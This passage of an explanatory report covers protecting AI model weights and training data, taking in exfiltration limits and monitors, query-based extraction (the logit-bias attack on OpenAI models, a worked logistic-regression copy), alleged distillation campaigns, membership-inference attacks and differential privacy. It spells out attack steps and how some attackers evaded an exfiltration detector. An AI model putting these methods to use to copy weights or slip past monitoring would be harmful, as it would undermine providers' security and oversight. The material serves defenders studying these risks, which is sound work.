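At 1 megabyte a second, compressing the weights 16-fold raises the thief's chance of stealing them undetected from 55% to 96%. RAND partly anticipated this problem. It advises owners to set limits on the assumption that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably less.

Strict limits also hinder legitimate use. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At 50 gigabytes a year, one installation could serve only about 4,500 such users. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this control. Some called it very useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic had put limits in place by May 2025 but called them preliminary. It expected rates to become low enough "over time" to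 make undetected theft very difficult.

An intruder could open customer accounts and, over time, use them to collect pieces of the weights hidden in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model would have produced the answers leaving a server. It also recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own.

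*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version of this check that can run after every answer without false alarms accumulating. Across four models, it quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed, the number that fixes the server's random choice of words. Some attackers who knew the seed leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token for 250 answers without being detected. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even the 62.5-gigabyte file would take about 17 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, which fit easily into 250 answers. The check is therefore useful for protecting weights but much less so for passwords and keys.

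The higher levels also ban personal devices near the machines, because the measures above don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### The same controls at a bank

The valuable parts of a bank's fraud detector are the store of past transactions, the code that computes the features, and the service that scores payments. The model itself may be small. An intruder could copy out a 50-megabyte file in under a minute even at 1 megabyte a second, so a limit on outgoing traffic does almost nothing to protect a model of that size.

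Such a limit helps protect the transaction store. Two billion records of 500 bytes each take up a terabyte, while the scoring service needs to send out only a short answer for each payment. But a thief can profit from a small part of the store, unlike a fragment of a language model, which may be worthless. The bank should set the alarm well below the size of the whole store. It can also delete records it no longer needs and give each supplier a short-lived credential for only the fields that supplier uses.

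The feature code is smaller still, and an engineer could remember the important parts. RAND leaves the design of language models out of its study partly because the design is also small and many people need to know it. The bank can restrict who reads the code and log who does, but it should assume that some of it will eventually leak.

For the scoring service, the greater risk may be that an intruder changes it, for instance by raising the score at which it blocks a payment. Requiring two people to approve changes is a good safeguard here. RAND's 24-hour wait is less suitable, because a bank facing a new wave of fraud may need to change a threshold within the hour. A second approver who is always on call is probably a better compromise. If an outside company runs the service, confidential computing could prevent that company's staff and intruders from reading payments during scoring, as long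 as the records are not also stored unencrypted elsewhere.

### Can a company keep out a state?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that nobody could defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

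Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and aim to make it possible to defend against such an attacker by 2028 or 2029. Laboratories would start now on the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, so they could switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. The weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and hardware would cap the outgoing data.

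Isolating systems in enclaves has serious drawbacks. Each enclave must fit in one building, and larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Staff would face vetting and monitoring modelled on government clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They also say nobody can yet reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks. Rosen accepts that isolation and tighter access could slow model development, but still wants better protection, with more government involvement. Free Press Journal also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who thinks the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more".

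The draft standard's central claim will remain untested until somebody builds such a network and skilled attackers try to break in. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a model that a company uses for its own research, which suits an isolated network. The standard does not address the hardest case RAND identified, in which a company sells access to the model and has to keep the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. For those machines, RAND proposed sealed devices that could run a model but never release its weights, though in 2024 it knew of no working example.

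## How can a model be copied by querying it?

Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its answers to queries, which doesn't require access to the weights file. An attacker can copy the simplest models exactly for a few cents. For large language models, the best-documented attacks either recover a small part of the weights or train a second model to imitate the first.

### Solving for the weights

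Logistic regression is one of the most popular methods for sorting records into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can reverse that last step. For a model with two features and a fraud probability of p,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. On the right, x₁ and x₂ are the features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is the constant. Each query in which the attacker chooses the features and sees p gives a linear equation in w₁, w₂ and b, so three queries are enough to find all three.

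Suppose a bank's detector uses only the amount of a payment, in hundreds of dollars, and the number of earlier payments on the card in the last hour. The attacker submits three payments.

| Amount | Earlier payments | Score returned (p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 0.0293 | −3.5 |
| $300 | 0 | 0.0759 | −2.5 |
| $100 | 2 | 0.1301 | −1.9 |

The first two payments differ only in amount. An extra $200 raises the log-odds by 1.0, so w₁ is 0.5 per hundred dollars. The first and third differ only in the number of earlier payments, and two earlier payments add 1.6, so w₂ is 0.8. Putting w₁ back into the first row gives 0.5 + b = −3.5, so b is −4. The attacker can now score any payment without querying the bank's model. For example, a $600 payment after three earlier payments has log-odds of −4 + 3 + 2.4 = 1.4, or a fraud probability of about 0.80.

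A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so copying a detector with 30 features takes 31 queries, as long as each query provides information the others do not. The number of payments the bank used to train the model does not affect this total.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At the prices Google then charged for queries, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. Using their own account, they also extracted a model from Amazon's commercial service with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes.

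The attack assumes that the attacker can set every feature and see a precise probability. Someone paying with a stolen card can do neither, because the bank computes the features and the card terminal shows only whether the payment went through.

### Why other models cost more to copy

If the service returns only a label, the attacker has no equation to solve but can search for the point where the label changes. Suppose the bank in the example blocks any payment with a score above 0.5. The attacker tries $512, then a higher or lower amount depending on the answer, halving the range each time. If the range starts at $0 to $1,024, the attacker can find the limit of $800 to within a dollar in ten queries. With ten more, made after one earlier payment, the attacker finds a limit of $640. The attacker has used 20 queries instead of three and knows which payments will pass, but not their scores,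 because doubling both weights and the constant would change the scores without changing any decision.

Tramèr and colleagues found that label-only attacks on more complex models needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probabilities. The copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. If the same multiple applied to the 30-feature detector, the attacker would need 3,100 queries, which someone with direct access to the scoring service could still send easily.

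Decision trees are harder to copy because they have no smooth formula to solve. A tree checks a payment against a series of conditions, such as whether the amount is over $500, and gives the same score to all payments that follow the same path. Most small changes to a payment therefore leave the score unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact score as a label for the path, and changed one feature at a time until the score jumped to find where the tree split. Copying a credit-scoring tree on a service called BigML took them 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. A detector that adds up the scores of hundreds of trees would be harder to copy this way, because a score would no longer identify a single path.

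Neural networks pass the features through layers of non-linear steps, so the attacker has to fit the copy by repeated adjustment and may get only an approximation. For a small network with 2,225 unknown weights, Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to reach more than 99.9% agreement. At the same five queries per weight, a language model with 70 billion weights would take 350 billion queries. The same methods would not work on a language model anyway, because it takes words as input and an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount to see how the output changes.

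### Recovering part of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted only the final layer. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, from the text so far. The final layer turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

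The weakness arises because the hidden state is smaller than the list of logits. If the hidden state has h numbers, every list of logits is a combination of the same h patterns. An attacker can collect the lists for many random prompts and count how many are not combinations of earlier ones. The count stops rising at h, which is the width of the model. On Pythia-1.4B, a model with published weights, Carlini and colleagues saw the count stop at 2,048, the correct width. The same calculation (a singular value decomposition) also recovers the final layer's weights up to an unknown h-by-h transformation, meaning the attacker has the correct weights expressed in different coordinates.

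Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers put a large bias on four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. They compared the five values, subtracted the bias and repeated this with the next four tokens until they had the whole list.

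| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the widths were right. The team did not recover the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure.

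OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do so. A provider could forbid customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also replace the bias with a list of banned tokens, which stops the attack but removes a feature that some customers use. Hiding the log-probabilities alone is not enough, because the researchers' best method without them still recovered each logit accurately with about four queries as long as the bias remained available.

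The stolen final layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models Carlini and colleagues tested, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the final one. The attack still mattered because it showed that exact weights could be extracted from a commercial language model, through two settings that had looked harmless.

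### Distillation by competitors

A competitor usually wants a model's capabilities, and it doesn't need the weights to get them. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when they use somebody else's model without permission.

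Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

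Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the account plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

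OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and said it had detected new methods for getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy and said it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".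 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

The advisory names the models each firm used, but at least one of its lists is hard to reconcile with the dates. NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have included later updates to DeepSeek's models without saying so.

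China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said American companies extensively distil Chinese models themselves, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to the AP report republished in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

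On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working a model writes before its answer, which providers keep from customers. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. It also covers a later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, to train their newest systems. That claim rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published technical records to support it.

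### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

American officials often call distillation theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House warning in April that described it this way. They argue that developers spend heavily to build a capability, and a competitor then deceives them to acquire it for a fraction of the cost. But distillation differs from stealing a weights file because the distiller receives only answers that the provider chose to sell, never the model itself.

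Breach of contract is easier to argue. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's rules exclude users in China. If the companies' allegations are accurate, the distillers broke those terms, and their use of false accounts might also amount to fraud. IBTimes UK notes that the allegations mainly concern service agreements and that no court has established that the conduct took place. China's Commerce Ministry disputes the terms themselves and calls the geographical restrictions unfair.

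There is also good evidence that American firms distil competitors' models. Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok and that the practice was common in the industry, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development. This weakens the claim that copying a competitor's outputs is inherently an attack, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts and disguised locations in the Chinese campaigns, which an ordinary customer would have no reason to use.

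### What distillation transfers

The student model learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of prompt the distiller sends, so a distiller who asks only about programming cannot directly copy the teacher's medical knowledge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that distillation mainly transfers style and that the most advanced abilities come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. He told reporters that reinforcement learning through a competitor's interface would be too slow and expensive.

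Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, shows how hard it is to settle whether a model was copied. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built it by copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Punto Informatico reports that Fable became publicly available on 1 July 2026 and that Moonshot announced K3 17 days later. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute doubts that distillation alone could produce such a strong model so quickly. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. The agencies nevertheless repeated in September that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable data for K3. Both sides could be partly right, since 17 days is too short to build a model of that size but might be long enough to add some Fable answers in a last round of training.

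In August, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions compared open models with the hidden reasoning of closed ones. When given the first few words of a closed model's reasoning, Kimi K3 sometimes continued in ways strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open model called Inkling did not show the same similarity to Claude. This suggests distillation, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish" it, according to *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* in The Indian Express. The models could also be similar because they learned from similar data.

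Lambert probably underrates how useful a strong model is for training another by reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as rewards. It also says that distillers collect tens of thousands of new tasks for a model to practise on. A student model trained this way has to find its own solutions and isn't limited to imitating the teacher's style.

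Safety restrictions may not carry over to a copied model. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is reasonable, because whoever trains the copy can leave the original model's refusals out of the training data. However, Anthropic published no tests of the distilled models to support its expectation.

### Which defences work?

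Rate limits, which cap the number of queries per account, do little against either kind of copying. No workable limit would stop someone who needs only 31 queries. The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 700 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts), which a keen programmer could easily reach. Some accounts must have been much busier, since Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. A distiller who reaches a cap can spread the work over more accounts, so a limit is useful only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

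Stricter identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on student, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had used most, but it has not published figures on how much this helped. Such checks do little against a proxy service that already has thousands of approved accounts.

**Coarser outputs.** Returning less information makes weights harder to extract, but rounding alone is a poor defence. If the bank in the earlier example rounded its scores to two decimal places, the same three queries would still give weights of 0.52 and 0.79 and a constant of −3.99, close to the true values. Returning only a decision is better, and removing the combination of bias and log-probabilities made the attack by Carlini and colleagues much more expensive. Random noise can also help, but enough noise to stop an attack may make the answers less useful to everyone.

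These measures do little to prevent distillation, because the distiller wants the same text that ordinary customers pay for. Providers can withhold a model's reasoning, but the Tübingen group found a way to recover it from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have since changed their interfaces to prevent this.

**Altered answers.** The three agencies recommend that providers secretly give suspected distillers answers that are less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a switch to a weaker model among the options. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get no warning, and that customer would have no way of knowing that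 the answers had become worse. A visible block would be fairer, but it would also alert a real distiller, who could then change accounts.

A provider can watermark its model's answers by steering the choice of words to leave a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. If a competitor's model later shows the same pattern, the provider has better evidence of copying than a general resemblance. A watermark does not prevent copying, though, and someone distilling the model may be able to weaken it by rewording the answers before training on them. Anthropic's list of countermeasures in February did not mention watermarks.

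**Detecting query patterns.** Providers can detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a prompt that may look innocent on its own. Other signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage at once. Detection has the most encouraging figures. Anthropic later said that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. IBTimes UK cites unnamed sources who said the restrictions had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. If so, the defence worked for Anthropic but moved at least some of the copying elsewhere.

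Anthropic produced those percentages itself, and it can count only the extraction it notices. A distiller who learned to pass as a normal customer would make the figures look better. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded earlier systems for detecting malicious queries. The agencies recommend that providers share what they find, which would help with campaigns spread thinly across several companies.

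A bank cannot rely on query volume to reveal copying, because copying a small fraud detector may take too few queries to stand out. Its best protection is to show outsiders only the decision and restrict access to the exact scores. If it sells scores to shops or other banks, it should assume that a customer could build a usable copy, and that a fraudster who obtained one could test fraudulent transactions on it without the bank seeing.

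## What can a trained model reveal about the people in its training data?

Anyone who can query a model, or has made a copy of it, may be able to learn about the people whose records trained it without breaking into the store of records. The most studied attack is membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and works out whether it was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested it on classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's, and found that these classifiers could be vulnerable. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

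How much a person's presence in the training data reveals depends on what the people in the data have in common. For a general fraud detector, it shows little more than that the person had a card with the bank. It would reveal much more if the model were trained only on customers who had fallen behind with their loans, or on patients with a rare disease.

### Why models leak

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, on the training records. The usual loss for one record is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99, and 0.69 if p is 0.5. The finished model usually fits the training records better than new ones of the same kind, because training used only the former. The gap is widest in an overfitted model, which has learned details specific to its training data along with the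 general patterns.

A model tends to leak most about unusual records. A weekly grocery payment resembles thousands of others, so the model would give it much the same score if it had not been in the training data. A fraud with an odd combination of shop, hour and amount may be the only one of its kind, in which case the model can learn its label only by memorising it. Some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy, according to theoretical work cited in NIST's taxonomy.

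### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record is a "member" of the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) tested this on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Some images are so easy to classify that any decent model has a low loss on them, whether or not it saw them in training.

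Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), allows for how hard each record is:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on data similar to the target's. Half of them include the record in question and half do not.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's true label, and converts it to log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the log-odds from the models that included the record, and another to the rest.
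4. The attacker queries the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at the log-odds it returns.

The result is the ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean μ and variance σ². If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses "member". The table works this out for two invented payments, with a standard deviation of 1 for every curve.

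| | Odd fraud | Ordinary purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds with the record in training | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean log-odds without it | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Target's probability for the true label | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Target's log-odds | 3.48 | 4.60 |
| Λ | 19 | 0.94 |

A loss threshold would rank the ordinary purchase as more likely to have been in the training data, because the target model classifies it with more confidence. The likelihood ratio shows that the model's output on the purchase is almost no evidence either way, while its output on the fraud is 19 times as likely if that fraud was in the training data as if it was not.

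### Why false alarms matter so much

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They judge an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in the image test, while the loss threshold found none.

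A low false-positive rate also matters because members are usually rare among the candidates. Suppose an attack finds 9.9% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 91% of its positive guesses are right. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, 9% are right, because the false alarms come from a much larger group. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that 9% to 50%.

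Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated how well the attack works. They trained models with standard measures against overfitting and had the attacker set the threshold using only shadow models. On images, when LiRA guessed that a record was in the training data, it was right about 91% of the time if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in 100 was. The records it flagged also varied considerably between runs. On this evidence, it would be hard to prove that a particular person was in the data, but a criminal looking for likely victims might find guesses that are right two times in three good enough.

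### Tests on tables of records

Most of this research uses images, but some recent tests use records more like a bank's. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a tabular foundation model, which is pretrained on artificial tables. With each query, the model also receives a set of labelled records, which are the private data. The researchers used five datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit applicants, and built 128 shadow sets for each attack. The table gives the average share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1%.

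| What the attacker sees | Attacker only sends queries | Attacker can also add records |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1.4% | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | 9.9% | 75.4% |

On the German credit data alone, an attacker who saw probabilities but could not add records found 10.9%. Hiding the probabilities removed most of the leak when the attacker could not add records, which is another reason for a bank to show outsiders only its decisions. However, the datasets had 748 to 5,404 records, and a single record has more influence in a set of that size than among a bank's millions of payments.

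Jebreel and Sánchez tested a neural network on part of a set of 197,324 shoppers' purchase records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack identified 4.5% of the records used in training. After they added stronger measures against overfitting, LiRA identified 0.8%, and the model's accuracy on new records fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. For a bank, that is a small loss of accuracy for the added protection, though the defence comes with no guarantee. Carlini and colleagues consider the purchase dataset too simple to be a good guide to real privacy risks.

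Many fraud detectors use decision trees. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran LiRA with 100 shadow models against several types of tree-based classifier. Risk depended on the settings chosen before training and did not rise with accuracy. The riskiest combinations of settings were much the same across datasets, so a bank can rule them out in advance. One warning sign is a branch that only a few training records reach, because its score then describes those few people. Preen and Smith stress that their checks can identify risky models, but that passing them does not prove a model is safe.

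Replacing real records with synthetic ones does not remove the risk of revealing who was in the training data. *MIA-EPT* (2025) infers this from synthetic tables without access to the model that produced them. It trains models to predict each column of a synthetic table from the others, then checks how well they predict a real person's details. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared many such attacks and found that none was always best. A bank that tests its synthetic data against only one attack may therefore miss a leak that another would find.

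### Large language models

Training shadow models takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a language model, so researchers long relied on weaker attacks. Some studies that reported good results had compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it, so their attacks may have detected the text's date instead of its membership in the training data. In fairer tests, the same attacks often did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked very little.

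Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text, and used 128 shadow models per attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

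LiRA did clearly better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. It reached 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and only 0.553 for the largest. More passes increased the leak, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A language model that a bank trained repeatedly on a small set of customer letters could therefore leak more than these averages suggest. The leading commercial models are far larger than any that Hayes and colleagues attacked, and nobody can afford to train 128 shadow copies of one, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation.

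Verbatim extraction, in which a model reproduces its training text, is a different risk. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had flagged most strongly in one model. Of these, 713 were in the model's training data, but the researchers could not extract any in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Commercial models can nevertheless reproduce some texts at length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered near-verbatim passages of books from four of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The last two did not need a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's restrictions. In most cases the output matched at least part of the first chapter, then often drifted from the original. The experiments covered few books, and all three named models are now old. This result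 is probably compatible with that of Hayes and colleagues, because a well-known book appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas most of the texts they tried to extract were used only once in training. A customer's details in a single letter are more like those texts.

### Recovering details the attacker does not have

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers all or part of a record. NIST describes several versions, which need different amounts of inside knowledge. Model inversion produces a typical example of a class, such as an averaged image of one person's face, but not an actual training record. Attribute inference fills in a missing detail about someone when the attacker already knows other details about them. Researchers have also reconstructed training records from the weights of small neural networks, and from a model when the attacker knew every other record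 in its training data. Few fraudsters would know that much, but an intruder who had stolen the weights of a small fraud detection model would meet the main condition for the first attack.

Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole. A competitor might estimate what share of the payments in a bank's training data were fraudulent. The bank would prefer to keep that figure secret, even though it doesn't identify anyone.

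### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a training procedure produces. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

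Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta), often around one in 100,000, is a small allowance for results that break the limit. If δ is 0, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. Seeing the model can therefore multiply an attacker's odds that the record was included by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach at most 2.718 to 1, or about 73%.

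| ε | Most an attacker can reach from 50% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Yet organisations often choose large values to preserve accuracy, and NIST notes that the 2020 US census release used 19.61. Measured leakage is often far below the guaranteed limit, because the limit has to hold against an attacker who knows everything except the one record. Wahdany and colleagues found that their private method reduced LiRA to near-random success on the German credit data at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. A better attack could still succeed more often, since the guarantee at ε = 10 would barely limit it. NIST recommends auditing private models as well, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether they can be detected afterwards.

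The most common way to train a private model is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It caps each record's influence on each adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise to the adjustment. Wahdany and colleagues instead divided the private records among several "teachers", which voted on the labels of made-up records. They added noise to the votes and gave the final model only the made-up records and the resulting labels.

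A bank also has to decide what counts as one "record". If a record is a single payment, the guarantee for a customer with 50 payments is up to 50 times weaker, so an ε of 0.1 per payment may become 5 for the customer. Fraud detectors need frequent retraining, which also weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest rule, two models trained on the same data with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, but the total still rises with each retraining.

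### What privacy costs when frauds are rare

Noise that hides one person also hides small groups. Suppose a bank publishes payment counts for each shop, with ε = 1. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1. This barely affects a count of 5,000 honest payments, but a count of two frauds may become one or three. A fraud detector trained with such noise has the same difficulty, because it must learn from few examples of fraud.

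Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of each class that a model classifies correctly, averaged across the classes. A model that labels every payment legitimate scores 50%, however rare fraud is.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |

DP-SGD was almost useless on these small datasets. It should do better on millions of payments, since the noise is spread over more records, but the number of frauds matters most. TabPATE kept most of the accuracy at ε = 10, where the formal guarantee is weak, but at ε = 1 it lost most of its advantage over guessing.

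The usual ways of compensating for how rare fraud is in training data can ruin the privacy guarantee. One is to copy each fraud until the two classes are equal in size. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud then appears 999 times, and Rosenblatt and colleagues show that an ε of 1 becomes 999. Another method, SMOTE, creates new frauds by blending similar ones. With 30 features, an ε of 1 becomes more than four million under their formula. They had better results from generating private synthetic data and training an ordinary tree-based model on it. Giving frauds more weight in a private logistic regression also helped, but a private neural network did poorly.

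Private training can also reduce a model's accuracy more for groups with few customers in the data. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) found that it widened the accuracy gap between men and women by about 5% in a set of photographs that was 30% male, even with a loose privacy limit (ε = 16.2). A bank should check whether a privately trained fraud detector blocks honest payments more often for customers in such groups.

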